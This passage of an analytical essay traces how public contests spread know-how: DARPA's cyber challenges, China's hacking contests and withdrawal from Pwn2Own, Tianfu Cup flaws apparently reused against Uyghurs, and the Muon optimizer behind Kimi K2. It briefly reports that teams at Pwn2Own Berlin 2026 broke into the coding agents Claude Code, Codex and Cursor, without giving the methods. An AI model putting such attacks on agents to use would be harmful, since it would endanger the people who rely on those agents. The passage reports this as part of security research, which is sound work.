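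By 2021 China had held at least seven of these contests, or a dozen counting preliminary rounds, and had dropped the word "international". The armed forces had also become more involved. In 2019 the People's Liberation Army (PLA) Information Engineering University, which belonged to the part of the PLA responsible for hacking, became one of the Qiangwang Cup's two supervisors. In 2021 a laboratory that Cary traces to the PLA's weapons-development department ran the Zongheng Cup, where teams could combine two people with a machine. DARPA was also funding research on combining people and machines, but Cary describes the similarity as convergence rather than copying.

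The Chinese prizes were small, about $50,000 compared with $250,000 in private contests. Cary argues that this matters little, because Party committees in universities and companies can encourage their organisations to enter. According to the Atlantic Council's *China Cybersecurity Technology & Innovation*, the contests also help the government find recruits for the police, the intelligence service and the PLA. Some winners gain places in national talent programmes, and others go into a national database.

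### What China took, and what it did not

The clearest transfer was the idea of the contest. The dates are consistent with this, Chinese officials wrote about the American contest by name, and the first Chinese version resembled it. DARPA had said it wanted "public proof" that machines could automate cyber defence, and such proof also convinces foreign governments. Britain's 1952 atomic test had a similar effect in France, where many had thought only a superpower could build a bomb.

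IntegrityTech, the company that has hosted all the Chinese contests, claims the Robot Hacking Game format as its intellectual property. DARPA planned no second contest and split the research into separate programmes. China kept running regular contests in this format for several years after the United States had stopped.

It is harder to say how much time this saved China. A military university that won thirteen months after the American final must already have had people who could analyse programs automatically, so the research would have continued without DARPA. But regular national contests backed by ministries would probably have started later, or not at all.

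The military gain by 2021 also seems to have been modest. Cary found that nobody had yet built a complete tool that could find, exploit and repair flaws, although the separate parts were progressing. Zhou Hongyi, chief executive of Qihoo 360, called automated flaw-finding an "assassin's mace", a weapon that lets a weaker side hurt a stronger one, but his company had an interest in promoting the field. Cary still expects state hackers to use whatever works, as they did with an iPhone attack from another Chinese contest, the Tianfu Cup.

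Huawei also seems to have sought the technology itself. After the 2016 final, someone claiming to represent the company contacted ForAllSecure, which ignored the approach, partly because it feared losing business in the United States. A researcher from another team had a similar conversation that "really went nowhere". DARPA had no rule against such talks. CyberScoop also reported that Huawei had downloaded angr, Shellphish's open-source framework for analysing programs without their source code. Shellphish's leader, Giovanni Vigna, said that nobody had to ask for it, since it was "available for the whole world to use", and he thought that the American company Cisco used it too. No public evidence shows what Huawei did with the framework.

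Written explanations also spread quickly. Seven weeks after the final, *Rise of the Machines* (Song, 2016), a set of slides in Chinese, covered the rules, the finalists and the design of Shellphish's system. Shellphish published a long account in the hacker magazine *Phrack* within about six months of the final.

Skill also moved with people. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) required the entrant to be a US citizen, a permanent resident or an American organisation, but allowed team members of any nationality. Chao Zhang, one of four leaders of the finalist team CodeJitsu, had a doctorate from Peking University and was a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley from 2013 to 2016. Zhang moved to Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2016, according to Researchr's *Chao Zhang*. Collins found moves like this very effective in passing on laser-building skills, and Zhang's probably transferred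 more know-how than the slides did.

Zhang was already very good at this work, though. The speaker biography *Chao Zhang* (2024), from the large security conference Black Hat, lists a second place in the 2016 human contest and the team's second place for exploiting flaws in DARPA's contest. Berkeley gained three years of Zhang's work, and in 2024 Zhang returned to Las Vegas to speak at Black Hat.

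### The AI Cyber Challenge

Cary recommended in 2021 that the United States hold public contests with prizes large enough to turn the winners into businesses. In August 2023, DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge, with $29.5 million in planned prizes. The health research agency ARPA-H joined as a partner, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI provided support.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the contest in *SoK*. The group, which included members of the winning team, had access to the organisers' data and the code of all seven finalists. The 2016 machines had attacked each other and worked on small programs built for the game. The new systems instead had to find and repair flaws in real open-source projects written in C and Java, and they could use large language models.

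Systems scored mainly by proving flaws and repairing them. An input that made the program crash or misbehave proved a flaw and earned 1 to 2 points, and a repair that kept the program working earned 3 to 6. Points fell over time, to half their original value by the deadline. Systems also judged whether warnings from other tools were correct. They earned extra points for linking the proof, repair and warning for the same flaw, and lost points for wrong links.

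Seven of the 42 teams in the August 2024 semifinal advanced and received $2 million each. In the final a year later, their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for language models. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, taking inspiration from old ones, so that a model could not recall the answer from its training data.

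Together the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Team Atlanta, whose members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. The New York company Trail of Bits came second, and Theori, a team from the United States and South Korea, came third.

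Sources disagree on how many flaws the organisers had planted. On the day of the results, DARPA counted 70, of which the systems had found 54 (77%) and repaired 43 (61%). DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* and Sabin (2025), in *New competition spawns a lifeline for critical infrastructure security*, both used that total. The contest administrator later reduced the total to 63 after a review, which raised the shares to 86% and 68%. Zhang and colleagues also count 63. One sentence in DARPA's corrected announcement gives 68% as the share of *found* flaws that the systems repaired, but 43 of 54 is 80%. In the semifinal the systems had found 37% and repaired 25%.

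The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18 of these flaws and 11 repairs just after the final, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 repairs.

Reliability affected the ranking more than clever methods did. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points against 219.4 for second place, mostly because its system kept working while its closest rivals' systems stopped partway through. Under laboratory conditions, Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 planted flaws using only a standard fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. They concluded that a system that reliably applied such basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

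The contest systems did find 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, though, mainly because language models could work out what kind of input a program expected. This matters for transfer because the teams' releases did not include the models.

### Why DARPA limited entry but published the results

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) allowed people of any nationality to compete but required each team's official contact to be a US citizen or permanent resident. The rules excluded government bodies of every country, including the United States, and anyone on the SDN list, the US Treasury's list of sanctioned people and organizations with whom Americans may not do business. A Chinese student at an American university could take part, but the military university that won in Wuhan presumably could not have entered.

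The finalists also had to release their semifinal and final systems under a recognised open-source licence within two weeks of the final. If a team refused, DARPA could publish its system anyway. The rule did not cover commercial products a system relied on, or intellectual property the team owned before the contest. The 35 teams that lost in the semifinal could keep their work private. Four finalists published on the day of the results, and the others did so later.

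Huawei had to approach ForAllSecure in 2016 because Mayhem was not public, but since 2025 it could have downloaded the winning system. The entry rule therefore did little to keep the technology from China. It mainly determined who could compete for the prize money, in line with the US law on federal prize contests, and ensured that each team had someone subject to US law.

The rule might also have reserved some know-how for the teams. For two years they had practice rounds, feedback from organisers and technical support from the leading AI companies, and some of what they learned is probably not in the published code. But foreign members could acquire this experience too, and much of the winning team came from South Korean institutions. A government that wanted to keep such skills at home would have needed a much stricter rule, and DARPA would then have lost some of its best competitors.

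DARPA published the systems because most of the code that needs protection is open-source. Volunteers often maintain it, and it runs in American power grids and telephone networks. A repair that the maintainers accept protects everyone who installs the update, including Chinese users. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said that releasing the systems would give defenders "a much-needed edge". Sabin names water systems, rural hospitals and local governments among the organisations that lack the staff to look for flaws themselves.

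Attackers can use the same software. An input that crashes a program is often the first step towards an attack, and someone who finds a flaw with these tools has no duty to report it. The contest's design reduced this danger somewhat. A repair scored three times as much as a proof of a flaw, and the systems did not have to turn a crash into a working break-in, as the 2016 machines sometimes did.

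Cost is a more serious problem for DARPA's argument. The seven teams together spent about $359,000 in the final, or about $152 per successful task, which is cheap compared with the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the systems need large cloud set-ups, which individual developers and small teams usually lack. A foreign intelligence service would not have this problem. DARPA and ARPA-H seem to have recognised it, because they added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that got their technology into real infrastructure software, and ARPA-H committed another $20 million to develop the technology for health care.

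Publication was probably still the better choice. A well-funded attacker could have built a similar system from public techniques and commercial models, but a volunteer who maintains a small library could not. Zhang and colleagues also gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, the inputs that triggered the planted flaws. It correctly repaired 33 of the 63 flaws at a total cost of about $120, although more than a third of the repairs that passed the automatic checks were wrong. Much of the ability to repair flaws was therefore already available in a commercial model.

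### Who has reused the published systems

It is unclear whether Chinese teams have reused the systems from the AI Cyber Challenge. Anyone can download and run open-source code without leaving a public trace, and Huawei's use of Shellphish's framework became known because a journalist asked about it. A citation in a Chinese paper, or recognisable code in a later Robot Hacking Game entry, would be good evidence of reuse.

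The reuse that is easy to document took place outside China. CSAW's *Cyber Reasoning Challenge 2026* (2026) is a student contest with the same basic tasks as DARPA's, open to teams from the United States, Canada, the Middle East and North Africa. It uses Team Atlanta's software for running and scoring entries, so students can concentrate on building their own systems. The organisers also supply two working examples to start from, one based on Claude Code and the other on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If a Chinese team can get a similar start from a general coding agent, proof that it downloaded one of the 2025 systems would not show that the download saved it much time.

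## Why China withdrew its hackers from Pwn2Own, and what followed

In DARPA's contests, machines searched mainly for flaws the organisers had planted. At Pwn2Own, an international hacking contest, people break into ordinary products such as phones, browsers and Windows computers, using flaws the manufacturers don't yet know about. Chinese teams came to dominate it, but they stopped competing in 2018 because their government didn't want them to. The government evidently thought China was giving away more at Pwn2Own than it gained.

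### How Pwn2Own works

According to Insurance Journal, Pwn2Own began in 2007 as a search for flaws in Apple's Mac OS X. It is run by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that pays researchers for reporting flaws. Teams demonstrate their attacks on up-to-date devices and explain each one in writing. If an attack works and the flaw is new, the team wins a cash prize. The organisers then tell the manufacturer and keep the details confidential for a while, so that it can fix the product before criminals or spies use the flaw. One Chinese team took over a well-protected Windows computer by typing a single address into its browser. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative remembers it as the best demonstration of a winning hack at the contest.

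Flaws like this can sell for far more on the private market. In 2018 MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, reported in *Chinese hackers are expected to put their country first* that contests paid up to $200,000 for a single find, while dealers paid up to $1.5 million for a reliable remote attack on iPhones. Many of the dealers' customers are government agencies, including America's National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ. The Chinese teams at Pwn2Own therefore probably passed up a good deal of money, presumably because winning brought them publicity and respectable customers.

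Chinese teams won 13% of the prize money at Pwn2Own in 2014 and nearly 80% in 2017. These figures come from Benincasa's *From Vegas to Chengdu* (2024), a study for ETH Zurich summarised in Uren's *How China's Cyber Ecosystem Feeds Off Its Superstar Hackers* (2024). In 2016 the organisers introduced the title "Master of Pwn" for the overall winner, and Chinese companies won it every time until they withdrew.

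The contest may have taught these teams something by giving them targets, deadlines and a reason to practise. But it gave them no data or code, and a few exceptional people could account for most of their rise. In *From World Champions to State Assets* (2024), Benincasa argued that China's huge cyber-espionage effort depends on a fairly small pool of elite civilian hackers to find critical American weaknesses.

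### The withdrawal and the rules that followed

In 2017 Zhou Hongyi, the founder of Qihoo 360, publicly criticised Chinese participation in foreign contests and argued that flaws found by Chinese experts should stay in China. His own company's hackers were among the most successful at Pwn2Own. Zhou also sat on a political advisory board to the government, which may have given his argument more weight. At the end of that year the government told Beijing Chaitin Technology, a security company, not to enter foreign contests. A company representative confirmed this to Yang in *China discourages its hackers from foreign competitions so they don’t help others*. The evidence that Zhou's argument caused the government's decision is mainly the timing. No Chinese team came to Pwn2Own in Vancouver in 2018. The organisers said "regulatory changes in some countries" had ruled out participation, and later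 confirmed that they meant China.

The Communist Party's cybersecurity commission and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued the written rules a few months after the Vancouver contest, in a notice dated 5 June 2018. Creemers and Triolo (2018) published it in English as *New Red Tape for Chinese Cybersecurity Competitors (Translation)*. The notice forbade people at foreign contests to give foreigners information about flaws that might endanger China's national security or the public interest. Anyone working on major state or military security projects had to register with the police before competing abroad. Contests inside China had to report dangerous flaws to the police and notify the manufacturer.

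Later accounts make the notice sound stricter than this. Uren describes a ban on attending contests abroad, and Cary and Benincasa (2024), in *Capture the (red) flag*, write that hackers had to apply to the police ministry to travel to them. The notice required only registration, and only from people on sensitive projects. But winning at Pwn2Own requires giving a serious flaw to foreigners, so for that contest the notice amounted to a ban. Insurance Journal reports that contestants in China had to tell the government about flaws before anyone else, but the 2018 notice doesn't specify whether the police or the manufacturer must be told first.

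In 2021 China extended its flaw-reporting duty from hacking contests to the whole industry. Insurance Journal reports that under the new rules companies must report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours and may not share them with anyone until the government has had a chance to deal with them. Violators risk stiff fines and legal action. China's foreign ministry told reporters that the rules are meant to prevent leaks and "explicitly support" giving information directly to manufacturers, including foreign ones. Even if manufacturers are told directly, Chinese officials would often learn of a flaw before users have a fix, because manufacturers usually need more than two days to write and release one.

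Cary and Benincasa say China adopted the policy because its officials had come to see software flaws as a national resource. An American government report on how hacking competitions train a workforce helped shape the domestic contests that China built as an alternative. A bureau of the Ministry of State Security translated and republished parts of the report in 2017. By 2024 China had 54 annual hacking contests.

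### What happened to flaws shown at the Tianfu Cup

China's replacement for Pwn2Own was the Tianfu Cup, which began in Chengdu in 2018. The June notice had discouraged large prizes, but the Tianfu Cup paid them anyway. In 2021 it gave out $1.9 million for attacks on Windows, iPhones, Chrome and other products.

At the first cup, held in Chengdu in November 2018, a contestant demonstrated an attack on the iPhone. Apple fixed the flaw in January 2019. In August 2019 Google revealed that hackers had been infecting iPhones through websites their targets visited, and one of the attacks closely resembled the one shown in Chengdu. The targets were Uyghurs, a persecuted Muslim minority from Xinjiang in western China.

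The attackers probably got their method from the contest. Uren treats the two attacks as the same, while Insurance Journal reports only "striking similarities". The iPhone attack combined several steps, and a close match across all of them is hard to attribute to chance, even though separate groups sometimes find the same flaw. If the state did take the attack from the contest, it avoided work that requires very skilled people. The attack was most useful for about two months, until Apple released a fix. After that, it worked only on phones that had not been updated.

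Further evidence came from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for the state under contract, after someone posted many of its internal files on the code-sharing site GitHub. In one chat, employees discussed a request to the Ministry of Public Security for flaws found at the Tianfu Cup. They also believed that provincial branches of the security agencies passed attacks from the cup to contractors. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council, who studied the chats, called the cup a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. The chats are good evidence that people in the business thought the cup supplied the state, but a request doesn't prove that i-Soon received anything. In March 2025 US authorities charged several i-Soon employees with carrying out cyberattacks for Chinese intelligence agencies. China rejects the allegations.

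The United States also collects flaws and keeps them secret. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools that it had allegedly stolen from the NSA. But American agencies find or buy flaws, and Childs points out that the NSA doesn't oblige researchers to hand them over. An American hacker can report a flaw to the manufacturer without it also reaching a spy agency, which has been much harder for a Chinese hacker since 2021.

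### The 2026 cup

Between 2022 and 2025 the Tianfu Cup was held only once, in 2023, when it focused mainly on Chinese products. The Ministry of Public Security organised its return on 29 and 30 January 2026, according to Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy*. The ministry announced the event only two weeks in advance, and the website was inaccessible from abroad. Researchers obtained the list of targets before it disappeared.

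VPN Central's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* gives the fullest description of the relaunched contest, but it comes from a consumer website and deserves some caution. The prize pool was 1 million yuan, about $140,000, and the organisers published no results. Western products such as the iPhone 17 and Windows 11 were targets again, alongside Chinese ones. The contest added AI platforms as targets, including Hugging Face, where people share models, and Ollama, which runs models on a user's own computer. It also added a track for AI agents that search for flaws.

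Qihoo 360 won the contest. Its security division says that its system of cooperating AI agents contributed to about half of the flaws it found there, and that the system has found close to 1,000 in all. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that Microsoft credits one of the claimed Windows flaws to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea, which is a reason to discount 360's claims a little. Benincasa, who analysed the claims, thought that 360's agents did not match Mythos, the Anthropic model that can find and exploit flaws largely by itself, but was more worried by 360's closeness to the state. Benincasa told Insurance Journal (2026) that under Chinese conditions, "improvements in discovery can translate more directly into offensive use".

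Pwn2Own had also added AI targets in May 2025, eight months before the new Tianfu Cup, so the Chinese organisers could have taken the idea from it. They may equally have chosen Ollama because many people run it on computers that anyone can reach over the internet. At Pwn2Own's Berlin contest in May 2026, teams broke into the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, according to Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). Every team Trend Micro asked had used a language model at some stage, and all said the models raised many false alarms while searching for flaws. The organisers paid out just under $1.3 million and passed the flaws on for repair.

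### What each side lost

Western software makers lost yearly reports of serious flaws from the contest's most successful teams. This also hurt many users in China, who have Windows computers and iPhones and depend on the same fixes. MERICS predicted in 2018 that Western products would become less secure as fewer skilled people examined them, which would make Chinese hacking easier.

American companies lost less from the withdrawal than the absence of Chinese teams at Pwn2Own suggests, because Chinese researchers kept reporting flaws directly to them for years. Between 2017 and 2020, Mingjian Zhou contributed to over 60% of the flaws that one Qihoo 360 team reported to Google for its Android phones. Yuki Chen accounted for 68% of another 360 team's reports to Microsoft. When Chen moved to Cyber Kunlun in 2020, 360's reports to Microsoft fell sharply and Cyber Kunlun's rose, because the skill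 moved with Chen, as it had with Collins's laser builders. Since 2021, the Chinese state has probably also received many of the reports that Chinese researchers send to American companies.

Some of them have also resisted being drawn into attacks. Qidan He, an accomplished hacker, lost his job at the shopping company Pinduoduo after refusing to take part in what he described as unlawful activities. Chinese researchers have told Uren's newsletter that they want to improve security worldwide and are not driven by nationalism. An open contest gives such researchers a legal way to help foreign users, and China's decision took that away.

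The West also lost sight of what the best Chinese teams can do. Childs describes a "veil" over their work, which outsiders now see only when someone uses it in a real attack. The United States would have limited its own view of Chinese capabilities in a similar way if it had adopted the proposed ban on Chinese companies in NIST's face-recognition test.

By withdrawing, China gained control over flaws that its teams would otherwise have disclosed. Some of its security companies lost prize money and international exposure. The government could accept these losses because the teams were already world-class and could practise at home. Withdrawing would have made less sense for a country whose teams still had much to learn.

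### How far the case applies to AI

Once a manufacturer repairs a software flaw and people install the update, nobody can use the flaw to attack them, including spies who had planned to. A Chinese team that showed a flaw at Pwn2Own therefore deprived China's intelligence services of something they could have used if it had stayed secret, at least until someone else found it.

Unlike a software exploit, an AI method still works after it is disclosed. A Chinese laboratory that explains a better way to train models can keep using it, and so can everyone who reads the explanation. The laboratory loses only its lead, and it may get improvements back, as happened when American and Chinese teams extended each other's image networks. A government therefore has less reason to keep AI researchers away from open contests than to keep hackers away from Pwn2Own. For the same reason, China's withdrawal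 doesn't show that Americans would gain by excluding Chinese AI teams. While Chinese hackers took part, they mainly helped Western defenders.

Requiring contestants to report their results to the state would also give the state less of the value in AI than it does in hacking. A working attack and a few pages of explanation give a spy agency nearly all it needs, but a recipe for training a leading model does not.

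AI systems that search for flaws blur this distinction, because a flaw stops being useful once someone repairs it, but the system can keep finding more. In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu said that its model GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). In June Zhou Hongyi presented a model from the cybersecurity company 360 as the "Chinese Mythos" and claimed it had found 3,432 flaws, of which the government had confirmed 105 (ChinaTechNews.com, *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”*, 2026). He said the model was 20–30% behind American ones.

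If such systems keep improving, a hidden flaw will be worth less to whoever is hiding it, because other people's systems will find it sooner. The owner of such a system will also lose less by disclosing a flaw, since the system can look for more. The system then becomes the thing worth protecting, and a contest where entrants submit only flaws doesn't reveal it. Some Chinese findings are still made public. On 30 November 2026, researchers at universities in Finland and China reported 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. They credited Chinese AI models with helping to find the weaknesses, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026).

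## How a public speed contest supplied the training method behind Kimi K2

Muon is a method for training neural networks. An informal group of researchers developed it in autumn 2024, in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In July 2025 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter language model trained with an extended version of Muon. Dated code, papers and citations document almost every step from the contest to Kimi K2.

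### The contest

In early 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a program that trained the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in about 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The researcher Keller Jordan turned the task into a contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants race to train a model on eight H100s until its loss on web text it has not seen falls to 3.28. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word or word fragment that came next. At a loss of 3.28, the model typically gives the correct word or fragment a probability of about 1 in 27.

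Jordan keeps the code and log of every record in a public repository, and each new contestant can start from the current record. Anyone who follows the speedrun gets a complete working recipe, whereas a face-recognition company gets only a score from NIST. The recipes are complete enough that *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* turned 19 of the records into tasks for AI agents, which receive the previous record's program and have to reproduce the next improvement.

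By January 2025 the record was down to 3 minutes, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and by late 2025 it was about 2.2 minutes. *NanoGPT Speedrun*, a machine-written summary of the repository, puts the latest record at under 90 seconds. Many of the 2025 improvements appeared only in the repository, not in papers or at conferences. A foreign engineer who checked the repository could have had them the same day.

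### What Muon does

To train a network, software calculates a gradient, which gives the effect that a small change in each weight would have on the loss. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The standard optimizer, AdamW, sets the size of the change for each weight separately. Muon works on a whole matrix of weights, W, at once. It keeps a running average of the gradients, B, replaces B by a matrix O with the same directions but nearly equal strengths, and subtracts a multiple of O from the weights:

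B ← 0.95B + G

O ← B with its strengths made nearly equal

W ← W − ηO

G is the newest gradient and η sets the size of the step. (Strictly, B is a fading total, in which older gradients count for less and less.)

The middle line is the new part. Any matrix is a sum of directions, each with its own strength, called a singular value. In language models, a few directions in the gradient are usually much stronger than the rest. Jordan suspected that the weak ones still matter for learning, and that a network learns faster if the strong ones don't dominate its updates.

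Calculating the strengths exactly would take too long, so Muon uses a shortcut. It divides B by its overall size, so that no strength is greater than 1, and calls the result X. It then applies this step five times:

X → 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

The step needs only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very quickly. Multiplying by XXᵀ keeps a direction unchanged and multiplies its strength s by s². Each application of the step therefore turns s into 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

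Suppose that B has two directions, with strengths of about 1 and 0.1 after scaling. The first step changes these to 0.70 and 0.34, and the second to 1.11 and 0.99, so a tenfold difference shrinks to about 12%. Three more steps leave both strengths near 0.7, because with these constants they never settle at exactly 1. Jordan had found that strengths between 0.7 and 1.3 did no harm, and so chose constants that raise weak directions as fast as possible. With the simpler constants 2, −1.5 and 0.5, the strengths would settle at 1, but the weaker one would reach only 0.39 after two steps. Jordan found the faster constants by an improvised numerical search, so another group that invented the same method would almost certainly have ended up with different numbers.

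Muon set its first speedrun record on 15 October 2024. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) reported in *Muon* that the method made training 1.35 times as fast. Over the following weeks, seven researchers set twelve more records, all using Muon.

Jordan thought success in the speedrun was better evidence than a paper. Researchers had published dozens of optimizers that supposedly beat AdamW, but hardly anyone used them, mainly because the comparisons had not set AdamW up properly. In the speedrun, anyone who could make AdamW perform as well could have switched back to it and taken the record, since AdamW needs less time per step. Jordan published Muon as code and a blog post and never wrote a conventional paper about it.

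### From the speedrun to Kimi K2

In late 2024 Jordan said nobody yet knew whether Muon would work on models with more than 20 billion parameters, or whether engineers could spread its calculations across thousands of chips. He also left open whether it would help only in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, or in later stages too.

Liu, Su and colleagues set out to answer these questions for Moonshot in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (February 2025). They cited Jordan's post and used the same three constants, five steps and momentum of 0.95. They found that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as the model and the amount of training text grew, and they made two changes to restore it.

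The first was weight decay, a standard part of AdamW that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. In a test on a model with 800 million parameters, plain Muon learned faster at the start, but some weights then grew too large. With weight decay, Muon ended with a lower loss than plain Muon or AdamW.

The second change corrected the size of Muon's steps. If all the strengths in a matrix with m rows and n columns are 1, the squares of its entries add up to the smaller of m and n. Dividing by the number of entries, m × n, gives an average square of 1 divided by the larger of the two. The typical entry is therefore about 1/64 when the longer side is 4,096, but 1/16 when it is 256, so some parts of the network move four times as far as others for no good reason. Liu and colleagues multiplied each update by the square root of its longer side, and then by 0.2 to match the usual size of AdamW's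 steps. With λ for the rate of weight decay, the rule became

W ← W − η(0.2 × √max(m, n) × O + λW)

An engineer could now replace AdamW with Muon and keep the old settings.

With these changes, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's computation to reach the same loss. Moonshot ran its own tests on models much smaller than Kimi K2, so the saving may differ at full scale. The company also trained a 16-billion-parameter model called Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), and published the model and the code for running Muon on many chips. Moonshot did all this within about four months of Muon's first speedrun record.

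A third problem on the way to Kimi K2 involved attention heads, the parts of a language model that score how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, Muon drove some of these scores above 1,000, which can wreck a training run. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes Moonshot's remedy, MuonClip, which checks each head after every update. If a head's highest score exceeds 100, MuonClip shrinks the two sets of weights that produce the scores. For example, if the highest score is 400, MuonClip halves both sets, which brings it down to 100 because the scores depend on the product of the two sets.

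Moonshot trained Kimi K2 this way on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss. On 17 July 2025, nine months after Muon's first record, the model ranked fifth overall on LMArena, a leaderboard where users vote on pairs of anonymous answers. It ranked first among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The evidence that an open contest contributed to a rival's leading model is more complete here than in any other case, from ImageNet to the hacking contests. Moonshot named its source, used the same constants and published the resulting code.

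Muon was only one ingredient of Kimi K2. The model's architecture closely follows that of DeepSeek-V3, another Chinese model. Bai and colleagues also had a language model reword good texts so that Kimi K2 could learn more from them. In a test on factual questions, training on ten reworded versions led to 29% correct answers, compared with 24% for training on ten repetitions of the original text.

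Moonshot also seems to have adopted Muon without the personal contact that Collins found essential for building lasers. Nothing in its papers points to a visit or an exchange of staff, and Muon's central step takes about fifteen lines of code. But Kimi K2 is more than 8,000 times the size of the speedrun's model, and the contest did not show how to train at that scale. Moonshot's engineers had to notice for themselves that weights and attention scores were growing, and work out what to do. A less skilled laboratory could have downloaded the same code and got much less out of it.

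### How other Chinese laboratories adopted it

Other leading Chinese developers followed within about a year:

| Model | Developer | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Changes to Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 15.5 trillion | weight decay, equal step sizes, clipped attention scores |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu | August 2025 | 355 billion | over 15 trillion | Moonshot's step size |
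| GLM-5 | Zhipu | February 2026 | 744 billion | 28.5 trillion | separate treatment of each attention head |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | ten steps and a second set of constants |

Zhipu, which later said that GLM-5.3 had found thousands of software flaws, used Muon to train nearly all of GLM-4.5's weights. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports Moonshot's settings of five steps, a momentum of 0.95 and an update size of 0.2. For its next model, Zhipu wanted to use a memory-saving form of attention, but Muon worked poorly with it. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that Zhipu solved this by splitting the weights by attention head and equalising the strengths in each piece separately. The attention scores then stayed stable without Moonshot's clipping.

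DeepSeek trained its earlier models without Muon. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists the switch to Muon among the new model's main improvements and credits both Jordan and Moonshot. DeepSeek's version runs ten steps. The first eight use 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315, the constants from Jordan's improvised search, and bring every strength roughly to 1. The last two use 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which Jordan's post gave as the simple alternative, and bring the strengths very close to 1. Because the first set of constants is arbitrary, its reuse would be strong evidence of copying even without the citations.

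By 2026 these laboratories were refining Muon mostly on their own. DeepSeek dropped Moonshot's clipping because its new attention design already limits attention scores. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) splits some attention weights by head, much as Zhipu had done, and reports better results than with the ordinary version. If the speedrun closed now, Chinese developers would lose very little of what they have learned from it.

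### What came back

Moonshot published its two fixes, its clipping method, its code and the trained models, so anyone in the United States could use them too. Jordan's repository links to Moonshot's paper and to an essay by one of its co-authors, Jianlin Su, on why the company chose Muon. The contest also benefited from Su's earlier work. The speedrun's code uses rotary position embeddings, a way of giving a network the order of the words, which Su invented.

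Contestants also tested Moonshot's changes. Ordinary weight decay did more harm than good on the speedrun's tiny model, but a more cautious form, which shrinks a weight only when the update is not already moving it towards zero, set a new record in 2025. Other developers built larger systems using work from both the contest and Moonshot. The American company Arcee cites Muon and Kimi K2 in its *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained with Muon that takes its control of attention scores directly from MuonClip.

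Muon seems to help mostly in pre-training. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reviews the evidence for later stages, when a model learns to follow instructions or carry out tasks. Nvidia's engineers saw only minor gains in those stages, and switching to Muon after pre-training a model with an older optimizer could make the model worse.

It is harder to say whether the leading American laboratories use Muon, because they publish little about how they train their models. They can read everything Moonshot publishes without publishing anything in return. Public evidence therefore probably understates the American gain, since Chinese companies that release their models also describe their methods.

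The speedrun remains open, and AI agents now take part. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) described two weeks in which the coding agents Codex and Claude Code worked on a version of the contest where entrants may change only the optimizer and a few related settings. Muon is the usual starting point. The agents ran about 10,000 experiments and cut training steps from 2,990, the best human result, to 2,930 by combining and tuning ideas that people had posted publicly. When the company required them to produce new ideas, they failed to improve on the baseline.

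A public record is now more useful to a rival than it was in 2024, because an agent can search the repository, test what it finds and keep what works. Every American laboratory has the same advantage. The agents of May 2026 still depended on people for ideas, though newer models may do so less.

### What secrecy might have delayed

Most of Muon's ingredients would still have been public if Jordan's group had kept it to itself. Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, multiplies the gradient on both sides by correction matrices calculated from past gradients. If they are calculated from the current gradient alone, each one multiplies a strength s by 1/√s, so the result is s × 1/√s × 1/√s = 1, which is what Muon aims for. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse pointed this out in a paper in September 2024, a few weeks before Muon's first record, and recommended the kind of repeated multiplication that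 Muon uses. They sent the paper to Jordan and became two of Muon's seven credited authors.

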